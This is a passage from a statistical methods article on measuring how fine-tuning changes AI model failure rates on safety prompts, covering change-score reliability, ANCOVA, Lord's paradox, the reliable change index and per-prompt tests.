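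Noise also makes it hard to find patterns in the changes. Suppose half the prompts are about fraud and half about hacking. The average failure rate falls by 7.5 points from 37.5% on the fraud prompts, and by 2.5 points from 12.5% on the hacking prompts. Topic has a strong correlation of 0.5 with the true changes, but with one answer per prompt, noise shrinks the observed correlation to 0.05. The five-point difference between the two topics' changes has a standard error of five points, so the developer has about a 17% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,100 prompts.

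Psychometricians can correct a correlation for unreliability by dividing it by the square root of the reliability. Here that means dividing by 0.10, which turns 0.05 back into 0.5. But it also multiplies the standard error by ten, from 0.05 to 0.5, so the corrected correlation is no better as evidence. In *Elementary Models for Measuring Change*, Lord (1962) recommended averaging repeated measurements to reduce the measurement error. With ten answers per prompt, the gap between fraud and hacking is about three standard errors from zero.

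Comparing fraud with hacking means comparing two averages, so averages and correlations do not differ in kind here. The comparison is harder because the developer is looking for a difference between two changes, each measured on half of the prompts. An intervention that helped with fraud but made hacking worse would leave a much larger gap, and the same data might show it clearly.

### How often change scores are unreliable

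Several defenders also disputed the claim that change scores are usually unreliable. Zimmerman and Williams argued in 1982 that gain scores can be highly reliable, and Rogosa and Willett followed in 1983 with an algebraic argument and a worked example. In a summary in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, Willett calls the belief that difference scores are "always unreliable" a standard myth.

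In 1996, Williams and Zimmerman traced the myth that change scores are inherently unreliable partly to the simplified formula. Textbooks often assumed that the before and after scores have the same variance and reliability, which makes change scores look least reliable. A strong intervention can alter both the variance and the reliability. For example, if the before scores have a reliability of 0.5, the after scores have a reliability of 0.9 and ten times the standard deviation, and the true scores correlate at 0.5, then the change scores have a reliability of 0.89.

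This matters for studies in which fine-tuning makes a well-behaved model misbehave. Suppose every prompt has a failure rate of zero before training and the rates from the 400-prompt example afterwards. The change score then equals the after score, with a reliability of 1/3 for one answer per prompt and 0.83 for ten. A developer could learn a lot from it about which prompts had gone wrong. Ranking prompts by how much they changed is much harder after a mild intervention on a model that already failed some prompts often and others rarely, because the old differences between prompts are much larger than the new ones.

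Williams and Zimmerman found another flaw in the textbook tables, which varied the reliability of the two tests while holding their observed correlation fixed. Less measurement error also raises the correlation, so it is more realistic to hold the correlation between the true scores, $r_T$, fixed instead. With equal variances and reliabilities, the formula becomes

$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho\,(1 - r_T)}{1 - \rho\, r_T}$$

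If the true scores on the two tests correlate at only 0.2, raising the reliability of both tests from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the change score from about 0.25 to 0.70. But if the true scores correlate at 0.9, the change score has a reliability of only 0.47 even when both tests have a reliability of 0.9. Williams and Zimmerman accepted that many change scores are unreliable in practice, and objected only to ruling them out by algebra. Edwards (1994) stressed that the conditions that make change scores unreliable, two positively correlated measures of modest reliability, are common in research.

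*Longitudinal Models of Reliability and Validity*, by Tisak and Tisak, credits Rogosa, Brandt and Zimowski (1982) with a different approach, in which researchers model how individuals change before asking how well they have measured it. This favours testing each person more than twice, and Willett later showed that one or two extra rounds can greatly improve the reliability of individual change. A developer could test intermediate checkpoints in the same way, but a single extra test halfway through training adds nothing to the estimate of a straight-line change, so extra answers at the start and end would help more.

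A developer who wants to rank prompts should therefore first estimate the reliability of the changes. *Estimating Difference-Score Reliability in Pretest–Posttest Settings* compares two ways of doing this on simulated data, and finds that estimates based on individual test items are less biased and more precise than those from the traditional formula. Here the separate answers to a prompt correspond to the test items, so the developer needs more than one answer per prompt. Even ten may be too few. In the 400-prompt example, the true changes have a variance of 0.0025, but an estimate of that variance from ten answers per prompt has a standard error of about 0.002, so the developer could hardly confirm that the prompts had changed by different amounts.

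## The case for adjusting for the baseline

Cronbach and Furby advised experimenters to compare the after scores of treated and untreated groups. That comparison ignores the before scores, which show which prompts were likely to fail anyway. Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) uses them. A regression estimates what share of a difference in before scores carries over to the after scores, and the developer subtracts only that share of the groups' starting difference. Medical statisticians generally prefer ANCOVA to change scores in randomized trials, but they have argued since the 1960s about what to do when the groups already differed.

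### Fitting the regression

Suppose each of the developer's 400 prompts covers a different topic. The developer picks half of the topics at random, includes them in the training data and holds out the rest. The model answers every prompt once before training and once after. The developer then fits

$$s_i^{\text{after}} = a + \beta\, s_i^{\text{before}} + \tau\, g_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if the topic was in the training data and 0 if it was not, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the equation fails to predict. The slope $\beta$ is the expected difference in after scores between two prompts in the same group whose before scores differ by one point. The coefficient $\tau$ is the estimated effect of including a topic.

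With one answer per prompt, the before score has only two possible values, which simplifies ANCOVA. The developer splits the prompts into those that failed before training and those that passed, compares trained with held-out topics within each group, and averages the two differences. Senn (2006), in *Change from baseline and analysis of covariance revisited*, explains the method with a similar case, an imaginary trial that admits only patients with one of two blood-pressure readings.

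If training cuts the failure rate by a fifth on the included topics and has no effect on the others, the expected results are:

| Before training | Held-out topics, after | Trained topics, after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed (100 prompts) | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Passed (300 prompts) | 16.7% | 13.3% | −3.3 points |

Weighting the differences by the number of prompts gives $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 3.3 = 5$ points, which is the true average effect.

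Both halves of the test go to the same model, so $\tau$ measures only the extra effect of including a topic in the training. If the training also makes the model safer on held-out topics, $\tau$ excludes that improvement. If several prompts share a topic, the developer should average their results first, because the random assignment was by topic.

### Why the slope matters

Senn writes the competing methods as versions of one formula. Let $\Delta X$ be the difference between the groups' average before scores and $\Delta Y$ the difference between their average after scores. Then

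$$\text{estimated effect} = \Delta Y - b\,\Delta X$$

Comparing after scores alone sets $b$ to 0. Comparing change scores sets it to 1. ANCOVA estimates $b$ from the data.

The choice of analysis matters because a random split rarely produces equal groups. Suppose the training did nothing, but the trained topics happened to show 6 points more failures at the first test. With one answer per prompt, reliability is 1/3, so the developer should expect 2 points of that gap to remain at the second test. Comparing only the after scores would make the training look harmful by 2 points. Comparing change scores would make it look beneficial by 4 points, since the gap shrank from 6 to 2. ANCOVA subtracts a third of the initial 6-point gap from the remaining 2-point gap, which gives the correct estimate of zero.

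All three methods give the right answer on average over many random splits, but the developer has only one split and can see that it is uneven. Senn argues that in a randomized trial the analysis should correct for imbalance in the observed scores, so measurement error in the baseline does not bias ANCOVA there.

A real trial went wrong in the way this predicts. Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, reanalysed data on 52 patients with shoulder pain who received either true or sham acupuncture. Lower scores on the 100-point scale meant more pain and worse function. The acupuncture group happened to start with better scores, and patients with better scores tended to improve less, so the original analysis of change scores underestimated the treatment. ANCOVA gave

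$$\text{follow-up score} = 24 + 0.71 \times \text{baseline score} + 12.7 \times \text{group}$$

For a patient who started at 50, this predicts 72.2 with acupuncture and 59.5 without.

*The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that change scores always correlate with the baseline, usually negatively, so the link between starting score and improvement is not limited to pain. If the before and after scores have equal variances and correlate at $r$, the correlation between baseline and change is $-\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$. For an unchanged model in the 400-prompt example, this is −0.58 with one answer per prompt and −0.29 with ten. Subtracting the baseline therefore does not remove its influence.

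### How much precision ANCOVA adds

ANCOVA also gives a smaller standard error. If the before and after scores both have variance $\sigma^2$, then subtracting $b$ times the before score leaves a variance of

$$\sigma^2(1 + b^2 - 2br) = \sigma^2\big[(1 - r^2) + (b - r)^2\big]$$

The second form shows that the variance is lowest when $b = r$, which is the slope the regression estimates when the before and after variances are equal. As a fraction of the variance of the after score alone, the variance is $1-r^2$ with ANCOVA and $2(1-r)$ with change scores. Subtracting the whole baseline therefore gives a higher variance than ignoring it when $r$ is below 0.5.

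Vickers and Altman report that when baseline and follow-up scores have a correlation of 0.6, a trial that would need 85 patients using follow-up scores alone would need 68 using change scores and 54 using ANCOVA.

In the 400-prompt example, if the training has little effect, the before-after correlation equals the reliability. With 200 prompts in each group, the figures are:

| | After score alone | Change score | ANCOVA |
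|---|---|---|---|
| Relative variance, one answer ($r = 1/3$) | 1 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Standard error, one answer | 4.3 points | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Relative variance, ten answers ($r = 0.83$) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Standard error, ten answers | 2.7 points | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

With one answer per prompt, the baseline is so noisy that even ANCOVA, which makes the best use of it, removes only 11% of the variance. With ten answers, ANCOVA removes 69%, and plain subtraction does almost as well. Vickers and Altman likewise consider change scores a reasonable alternative when the correlation between baseline and follow-up scores is above about 0.8. The developer gains far more here from collecting extra answers than from choosing ANCOVA over subtraction.

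### Training on the worst topics

Developers often have a good reason not to randomize, since they would rather train on the topics the model handles worst. ANCOVA can still work in that case. Van Breukelen (2006), in *ANCOVA versus change from baseline*, concludes that only ANCOVA is unbiased of the two methods when the baseline score determines who gets the treatment.

Suppose the developer samples ten answers per prompt and trains on the topics with the most failures, which start 30 points above the rest. If the training has no effect, regression to the mean shrinks the gap to 25 points. Change scores would show a 5-point improvement, as large as the real effect in the 400-prompt example. ANCOVA subtracts 0.83 times 30, which is 25, from the remaining gap and correctly gives an estimate of zero.

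The University of Virginia Library's *Regression to the Mean and Change Score Analysis* simulates this problem with 500 blood pressure datasets, a before-after correlation of 0.8 and no treatment effect. When the patients with higher readings went into the treatment group, change scores produced a significant result almost every time. ANCOVA did so about 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

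Senn notes that this protection requires a linear relationship between baseline and outcome and an effect that is the same at every baseline level. The developer must also adjust for the score that decided the assignment. If a pilot run picked the topics and a fresh run supplied the baseline, adjusting for the fresh run alone would leave some bias. The groups should also overlap in their baseline scores. If the developer collected one answer per prompt and trained on every topic that failed, the before score and the group would be the same variable, and no regression could separate their effects.

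### When the baseline cancels out

Each patient in a trial gets one treatment or the other. A developer can copy the original model, fine-tune one copy with the ingredient under test and another without it, and give both the same prompts. Domingues and colleagues did this for most of their training sets. For every prompt, and so for the average,

$$(\text{treated} - \text{base}) - (\text{control} - \text{base}) = \text{treated} - \text{control}$$

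The original model's score cancels out, along with its noise. ANCOVA cannot improve on this, because the two groups have identical baselines, so $\Delta X$ is exactly zero and the estimate is the same for any slope.

The developer can still get the standard error wrong. With one answer per prompt and no true effect, each model's change from the base has a standard error of 2.5 points. The paired difference between the treated and control models also has a standard error of 2.5 points, because both changes contain the same noise from the base model, and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Treating the changes as independent gives 3.5 points, which would be correct if the developer ran the base model separately for each comparison.

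This design is also much more precise than splitting the prompts between trained and held-out topics. To reach 2.5 points with one answer per prompt, the split design would need about 1,070 prompts, even with ANCOVA. The base model's score adds nothing to the estimated difference between the two fine-tuned models, but it is still useful for other purposes, such as checking whether the control model also changed.

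### Lord's paradox

Baseline adjustment is most controversial when the groups existed before the study. In 1967 Lord described a university that weighs its students in September and again in June to learn how the dining-hall food affects them and whether the effect differs by sex.

One statistician compares averages and sees no sign of any effect, because the girls weigh the same on average in June as in September, and so do the boys. A second statistician uses ANCOVA and finds that boys gained significantly more than girls who had started at the same weight. Lord thought the data clearly supported both conclusions. He concluded that "there simply is no logical or statistical procedure" that researchers can count on to allow for such differences between existing groups.

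If a boy and a girl weigh the same in September, he is probably light for a boy and she is probably heavy for a girl. By June, each tends to move toward the average for their own sex, so the boy tends to gain weight and the girl tends to lose it.

Holland and Rubin (1982), in *On Lord's Paradox*, answered that both statisticians had described the data correctly. But all the students ate in the dining halls, so any causal claim about the diet depends on an assumption about what they would have weighed on other food. The first statistician would have to assume that their weights would have stayed the same, and the second that their weights would have followed the regression line. Neither assumption can be tested with the data.

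Pearl (2016), in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, thought this did not explain how boys could gain more than girls at every September weight yet show no difference overall. Pearl's explanation is that far more girls than boys are in the lighter groups, so the overall comparison mixes the groups in different proportions for each sex. In Pearl's account, sex affects June weight directly and also through September weight. Both statisticians were right because they estimated different quantities. The first estimated the total effect of sex on weight gain, and the second estimated the direct effect with September weight held fixed.

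Pearl also discusses a version that compares two dining halls with different diets. If heavier students tend to choose one hall, starting weight influences both the diet and the final weight. The researcher then has to adjust for starting weight, and the second statistician is right. The right analysis of the same numbers can therefore depend on how the groups were formed.

Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, reject the idea that the statisticians were asking different questions. They argue that change scores and ANCOVA can both target the same quantity, the part of the change not determined by the starting value, and that the two methods tend to err in opposite directions. In their simulation, boys weighed 12 kg more than girls at both times, and the true direct effect of sex on June weight was 6 kg. Change scores gave an estimate of zero. ANCOVA gave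 6.0 kg when the baseline was free of error, 7.8 kg with one noisy baseline measurement, and 7.0 kg with the average of two.

### Noisy baselines and ready-made groups

The simulation points to the main danger for a developer who compares existing groups of prompts. Suppose the model fails 35% of the time on medical prompts and 15% on legal prompts. The developer fine-tunes it on medical examples only, but the training has no effect. The model answers each prompt ten times, and the reliability within each topic is 0.83.

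The true gap is 20 points both times. Noise in the before scores flattens the regression slope from 1 to 0.83, so ANCOVA subtracts only 16.7 points:

$$20 - 0.83 \times 20 \approx 3.3$$

The developer would conclude that the medical training raised the failure rate by 3.3 points. If a medical prompt and a legal prompt each failed 25% of the time in the first test, the medical prompt was probably lucky and the legal prompt unlucky. Their expected failure rates on the retest are therefore 26.7% and 23.3%, and this difference appears in ANCOVA as an effect of the training.

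Testing more prompts makes the false effect more likely to be statistically significant. With 200 prompts per topic, as spread out as those in the 400-prompt example, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the false effect would be significant a little over half the time. With thousands of prompts, it would almost always be significant. Collecting more answers per prompt does help.

Change scores give the right answer in this case, since 20 minus 20 is zero, but they fail if the training has a general effect. Suppose it cuts the failure rate by a fifth on every prompt, medical or legal. The gap then shrinks from 20 points to 16, and comparing change scores wrongly attributes those 4 points to a special benefit of the medical examples.

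| False effect of the medical examples | Model unchanged | Every rate cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Change scores | 0 | −4.0 points |
| ANCOVA, one answer per prompt | +13.3 points | +10.7 points |
| ANCOVA, ten answers | +3.3 points | +2.7 points |
| ANCOVA, 100 answers | +0.4 points | +0.3 points |

The two methods err in opposite directions in the right-hand column, as Tennant and colleagues would expect. Extra answers bring the ANCOVA estimate close to the true value but leave the error in the change scores the same.

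Statisticians disagree about which risk is greater. Van Breukelen thought change scores seemed less biased than ANCOVA for existing groups. When he reanalysed a study of depression prevention, change scores suggested that the treatment worked and ANCOVA suggested that it did not. *Do not adjust for the baseline value in observational studies* (2021) argues against adjustment because it answers a different research question. Senn thought ANCOVA would often be biased in such studies and change scores "almost certainly so". He challenged readers to design an experiment in which change scores were valid, ANCOVA was not, and the result still had a causal meaning.

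Part of Senn's argument was that people's true values drift at different rates, so a gap between two groups would not stay constant even without treatment. This is a good objection for blood pressure, but a language model with fixed weights does not drift, so the gap between its failure rates would stay the same without further training. Change scores are therefore safer for a model whose weights stay fixed than for a patient. But the developer is asking what the same training would have done without the medical examples, and the table shows that training unrelated to either topic can shrink a gap.

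A developer who has to compare existing groups can sample many answers for the baseline, or estimate the reliability within each group and divide the slope by it. In both columns of the table, dividing the slope by 0.83 would remove the error from the ten-answer estimate. But if the developer had picked the training topics by their measured scores, the same correction would raise the slope to 1, turn ANCOVA back into a comparison of change scores, and restore the false 5-point improvement.

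Better measurement does not correct for other causes that affect both a topic's baseline and its later score. When Tennant and colleagues added such a cause, physical activity, to their simulation, ANCOVA gave 2.4 kg instead of 6 kg even with a perfectly measured baseline. Van Breukelen recommends two control groups and two baseline measurements for studies of this kind. With two baselines, a developer could at least check whether the gap between topics was stable before training.

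### When the effect depends on the baseline

The standard ANCOVA equation has one slope for both groups, so it assumes that the effect is the same at every baseline level. This assumption is false in the 400-prompt example, where training lowers the failure rate by 10 points among prompts that failed the first test and by 3.3 points among those that passed. With a random split, the single estimate of 5 points is still a sensible average, but reporting it alone leaves out this difference.

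A recent experiment on persuasion had the same problem with human data. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 835 people to read texts on ten political issues. One group read neutral texts and another read texts by GPT-4. The other three read texts from successive stages of one fine-tuned model, which was trained first on conspiracy material, then on persuasive arguments, and then on preferences between arguments. The before and after scores measured the participants' attitudes, so the baseline was a property of the readers rather than the models.

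Dalmiere and colleagues planned an ANCOVA with each person's average change in attitude as the outcome and their starting attitude as the covariate. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) explains that a change score adjusted for the baseline is equivalent to an after score adjusted for the baseline. Subtracting the before score from both sides of the equation lowers the slope on the before score by 1 but doesn't change $\tau$, so the estimated effect is the same.

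The check for equal slopes failed, $F(4, 825) = 5.33$, $p < 0.001$, which means the effect of the texts depended on people's initial views. Dalmiere and colleagues therefore added a regression with a separate slope for each group. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the study was not preregistered. In this regression, the advantage of the model trained on persuasive arguments over the one trained only on conspiracy material was 0.146 points for people with low starting scores, 0.075 for those in the middle and 0.019 for those with high scores. The middle figure matches the simple difference between the two groups' average changes.

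The other estimates from that regression are harder to accept. GPT-4's texts and the neutral texts produced nearly identical average changes, 0.055 and 0.056, yet in the regression GPT-4's texts are ahead by 0.127 at the middle starting score. In randomized groups, the difference in average changes and the regression estimate should roughly agree. The main finding, that training on persuasive arguments made the texts more persuasive, does not depend on these estimates.

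Dalmiere and colleagues also questioned whether the starting attitude was a useful covariate, because its coefficient was not significant ($p = 0.155$). But when the outcome is change, that coefficient equals the slope for predicting the later attitude from the starting one, minus 1. A value near zero means that people's later attitudes followed their starting attitudes almost point for point. The starting attitude was highly informative, but subtracting it to calculate change had already accounted for nearly all of that information.

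In a small test, passing an equal-slopes check is weak evidence that the slopes are equal. In the 400-prompt example with one answer per prompt, the check would detect the difference between the 10-point and 3.3-point effects only about one time in ten.

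## The case for testing each prompt against its own error

ANCOVA estimates how training affects groups of prompts. A developer may also need to know about a single prompt, for instance whether fine-tuning made the model more willing to explain how to make a particular poison. Clinical psychologists use the reliable change index (RCI) for single patients. It divides the change in a patient's score by the standard error that measurement error alone would produce.

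Jacobson and Truax (1991) set out the usual version in *Clinical Significance*. They thought averages were a poor way to judge therapy. If an obesity treatment takes two pounds off the average patient and an untreated group loses nothing, the effect size can be large if people vary little, even though the loss is trivial. Averages also hide how differently patients respond. Jacobson and Truax therefore counted a patient as recovered only if the patient finished within the healthy range and changed by more than measurement error would explain. The reliable change index (RCI) tests the second condition.

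### Deriving the cut-off

On a test with reliability $\rho$, a share $1-\rho$ of the observed variance is error. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of one score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

A change score contains two such errors. If they are independent, their variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is

$$S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{SE}^2}, \qquad \mathrm{RCI} = \frac{x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

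If the errors follow a normal distribution, an unchanged patient has a 5% chance of an RCI above 1.96 or below −1.96. Jacobson and Truax give the example of a patient whose score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is 4.74 and the RCI is 3.16, so the patient has reliably changed. But the patient's score is still below 50, the midpoint between the patients' average of 40 and the healthy average of 60, so the patient has improved but not recovered.

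The first version of the index, from 1984, left out the square root of two. *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025) credits Christensen and Mendoza with adding it in 1986. Without it, about 17% of unchanged patients would pass the cut-off instead of 5%.

Maassen (2004), in *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, argued for another correction. The formula above assumes that both scores are equally noisy, but treatment can change the variance. Maassen preferred a version that allows for this, which amounts to using a separate error for each occasion:

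$$S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{before}}^2 + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{after}}^2}$$

This hardly matters in the 400-prompt example, because the two errors are almost equal. It matters a great deal for a model that never failed before training. Its before scores have no error, so the original formula would give a standard error of zero, and a single bad answer after training would count as a reliable change.

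Temkin and colleagues had used a different standard error, the spread of the differences observed in people who should not have changed. Maassen argued that this double-counts variation in practice effects (improvement from having taken the test before). A reply, *Standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, argued that Maassen's "classical approach" gives poor estimates. A developer can largely avoid this dispute by running the unmodified model twice and measuring the spread of the differences directly, because an unmodified model has no practice effects.

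### What the index misses

In *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, McAleavey (2021) concluded that the RCI is the best available method in only a few situations, mainly because it misses so many real changes. The article's 2023 supplement includes an example of a patient whose true change equals $S_{\text{diff}}$. The index detects this change 17% of the time. When it does, the observed change is on average 2.5 times the true one, because only patients with a large measurement error in the direction of the change pass the cut-off. A true change must be nearly four times $S_{\text{diff}}$ for detection to be almost certain.

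The supplement also shows that the direction of the observed change gives the right answer more often than the RCI whenever the true change is not zero. This comparison counts the RCI as wrong for every patient below the cut-off. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, calls those patients "indeterminate" rather than unchanged, which makes the index's low sensitivity less misleading. Blampied defends the RCI as a simple reminder that all scores contain error, but warns against basing any decision about a client on the RCI alone.

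The 400-prompt example shows that the index can detect little after a mild intervention. With ten answers per prompt, $S_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.16 and the cut-off is 0.31, so a prompt has to change by at least four answers in ten to exceed it.

| Expected result for 400 prompts | Model unchanged | Every failure rate cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably improved | 9 | 21 |
| Reliably worse | 9 | 3 |
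| Indeterminate | 383 | 376 |

The intervention improved results on all 400 prompts, but the index flags only 24 as changed and wrongly shows three of those as worse. It would flag about 17 even if the model had not changed. By contrast, the average score from the same data is about six standard errors from zero.

Evaluators therefore need to compare the share of flagged cases with the share in an untreated group. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, which reports an experiment on 968 people who practised comforting an AI conversation partner. The RCI flagged 4.5% of those who received no coaching, close to the expected 5%. Of those who received personalized feedback from an AI coach, 21.6% reliably improved and 0.4% reliably declined.

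### Testing two model updates question by question

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied the RCI to language models, treating each test question as a patient. The test had 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, using the 7- or 8-billion-parameter version of each. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7. To estimate reliability, Cacioli repeatedly split the ten answers into two random halves, correlated the halves and corrected for each half having only five answers.

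Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to 3. For Llama, 79% of questions showed no reliable change, and for Qwen, 72%, largely because the models got many questions right every time or wrong every time. Among the rest, some improved and others deteriorated. For Qwen, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably deteriorated, so large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the average. On half of these 560 questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by nine or ten.

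The changes also differed by subject. Qwen got worse on more law questions than it improved on, and Llama did the same in physics, although both models improved overall. A lawyer who switched to Qwen 3 for its higher average would have got a model that did worse on the law questions.

The Llama counts are inconsistent. Cacioli reports 426 reliably changed questions in one place, but 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591, in another. The two counts may come from different cut-offs. The published cut-off of 0.167 requires a change of two answers in ten, but the reported reliabilities, combined with the spread of scores across all 2,000 questions, imply a cut-off slightly above 0.2, which requires a change of three. For Qwen, both calculations require a change of two answers and the counts agree, so the Qwen figures are safer evidence.

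Using only the Llama pair and the lower count, Cacioli also checked how well a single greedy answer, sampled at temperature zero, would have detected the changes. Greedy answers showed no change on 179 of 425 reliably changed questions, or 42%. A model that goes from 90% to 60% correct on a question may well give the same greedy answer both times. The greedy verdict changed on 329 questions, and 83 of these had no reliable change according to the RCI. In the abstract, Cacioli describes this as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged questions, but 25% is the share of greedy flags that the RCI did not confirm. Greedy answers falsely flagged about 5% of unchanged questions. Both comparisons assume that the RCI's verdicts are right.

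MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, so only part of this applies to alignment. The statistics still apply because a verdict of harmful or harmless is also a yes-or-no score, and a small average change can still hide large changes in both directions. The amount of change may differ, because Qwen 3 is a new generation of model, whereas an alignment fine-tune starts from the model it is compared with. Multiple-choice questions also have an answer key, but a grader in an alignment test could misread all ten answers to a prompt in the same way, and that agreement would count as precision in the RCI. Even a real change on one prompt might disappear if the developer repeated the training with another seed.

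### How often the index flags an unchanged prompt

The RCI uses one standard error for every prompt, but the variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.25 for a prompt at 50% and about 0.02 for one at 2%. Human tests have a similar problem. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* (Chalmers and Campbell, 2025) describes earlier simulations in which a constant error made the index report change too rarely near the ends of the scale and too often in the middle. In *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research*, Murray, Vollmer and colleagues (2021) likewise consider it unlikely that a test measures everyone equally well.

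Take a question that both model versions answer correctly 50% of the time. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the numbers of correct answers out of ten from the old and new versions. With a cut-off of 0.167, the index flags the question if $X$ and $Y$ differ by two or more. The number of correct old answers plus the number of incorrect new ones, $X + (10 - Y)$, has the same distribution as the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. The two scores differ by less than two only if that total is 9, 10 or 11:

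$$P(|X-Y|<2) = \frac{\binom{20}{9}+\binom{20}{10}+\binom{20}{11}}{2^{20}} = \frac{520{,}676}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.497$$

So the index flags this unchanged question about 50% of the time, ten times the intended rate. Even a three-answer cut-off would flag it 26% of the time.

| True rate of an unchanged prompt | Two answers (Cacioli's cut-offs) | Four answers (400-prompt example) | Fisher's exact test |
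|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 24% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 43% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 11.5% | 1.3% |

The figures for rates above 50% mirror those for rates below 50%. With the two-answer cut-off, the false-flag rate stays below 5% only for questions that the model gets right less than about 3% or more than about 97% of the time.

Cacioli's cut-offs are low because the models answered so many questions the same way every time. Those questions add almost no error, so they reduce the average error that the index applies to all the others. A developer could cause the same problem by adding prompts that never fail. Adding 400 of them to the 400-prompt example would halve the average error variance and lower the cut-off from four answers to three. The chance of falsely flagging a prompt whose true failure rate stayed at 50% would then rise from 11.5% to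 26%. *Improving the Reliability of the Reliable Change Index* raises the related objection that the cut-off has sampling error of its own, because researchers estimate it from a sample.

Cacioli acknowledges that a single error term is a simplification, but considers the analysis conservative because using separate errors for different levels of difficulty flagged even more questions. Those extra flags do not make the original ones more trustworthy. A question at 50% accuracy has a true $S_{\text{diff}}$ of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/10}$, or 0.22, which gives a cut-off of 0.44, so correctly allowing for difficulty would make the test much stricter for such questions.

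Cacioli also ran a permutation check, randomly shuffling the version labels 1,000 times and counting reliable changes after each shuffle. For Qwen, 95% of shuffles gave no more than 299 improvements. The 306 observed improvements exceeded this limit, and the 254 deteriorations did not. But if a shuffle swaps the two versions' complete sets of ten answers, it only turns an improvement into an equally large deterioration. The total stays at 560, and chance would split it into about 280 each way, with a 95% limit of about 299. This matches the limit from the shuffles, which suggests that the check tests whether improvements outnumber deteriorations. It cannot show how many of the 560 flagged changes are false.

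For Llama, the limit of 229 similarly fits random splits of 426 flagged questions, but Cacioli compared it with the 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations from the larger count. The smaller count has about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below the limit. A null test that counts the flags between two sets of answers from the same version would be more informative.

The main Qwen finding holds despite these problems because the movements were large. About 472 of the 560 flagged questions moved by at least four answers. Cacioli's analysis of changeable questions covered 652, excluding those that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Even if the rate of correct answers had stayed at 50% for all 652, only about 75 would move that far by chance.

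### Giving each prompt its own test

The simplest repair is Fisher's exact test, which needs no estimate of reliability and no normal distribution. Suppose a prompt produces five failures in ten answers before training and one afterwards. If nothing changed, the six failures are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 20 answers. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to one is

$$p = \frac{2\left[\binom{10}{0}\binom{10}{6}+\binom{10}{1}\binom{10}{5}\right]}{\binom{20}{6}} \approx 0.14$$

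This change is not significant, although the observed failure rate fell by 40 points and the RCI would have flagged it. A prompt that starts with five failures in ten answers reaches significance only if it falls to zero or rises to ten. The test's false-flag rate is well below 5% at every failure rate because ten answers allow only a few possible p-values, and the effective cutoff is the largest of these below the 5% limit.

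The drawback of testing each prompt against its own error is low sensitivity. In the 400-prompt example, a prompt whose failure rate falls from 90% to 72% has only about a 4% chance of a significant result with ten answers before training and ten after.

A beta-binomial model estimates how failure rates vary across the whole test, then combines that distribution with each prompt's own answers to estimate the prompt's failure rate. With the Beta(0.5, 1.5) distribution from the example, a prompt with no failures in ten answers gets an estimated failure rate of $0.5/12$, or 4%, instead of zero. The model also gives a range of plausible rates for each prompt, which is wider for prompts with failure rates near 50%.

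*Don't Pass@𝑘* takes a similar Bayesian approach to comparing models on repeated answers, and treats a gap as meaningful when the two credible intervals do not overlap. Applied to single prompts, this rule would be stricter than Fisher's test. If all failure rates are equally plausible beforehand, five failures in ten give a 95% interval of about 23–77%, and none in ten gives 0–28%. These intervals overlap, even though Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.03. A developer should look at the distribution of the difference between the two failure rates rather than compare their intervals.

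A hierarchical model goes further and estimates how the changes vary from prompt to prompt. One version works with the log-odds of failure:

$$\log\frac{p_i^{\text{after}}}{1-p_i^{\text{after}}} = \log\frac{p_i^{\text{before}}}{1-p_i^{\text{before}}} + \mu + \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical shift and $\tau$ describes how much individual prompts depart from it. If $\tau$ is small, the model pulls each prompt's estimated change strongly towards the typical shift. In the 400-prompt example, its estimates would probably show a small improvement on nearly every prompt, which is much closer to the truth than the RCI's list of 21 improved and three worse.

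Psychometricians have developed comparable methods with item response theory, which models the answer to each test item and lets the error depend on a person's level. In *Identifying meaningful change on PROMIS short forms in cancer patients*, the classical index required a change of 7.1 points in depression for every patient, while the item-response version required between 3.8 and 13.9 points, depending on the patient's starting level. Chalmers and Campbell added information about how the whole group had changed. In their simulations, this generally improved the false-positive rate and detected more real changes, but it introduced a small bias for people who had not changed.

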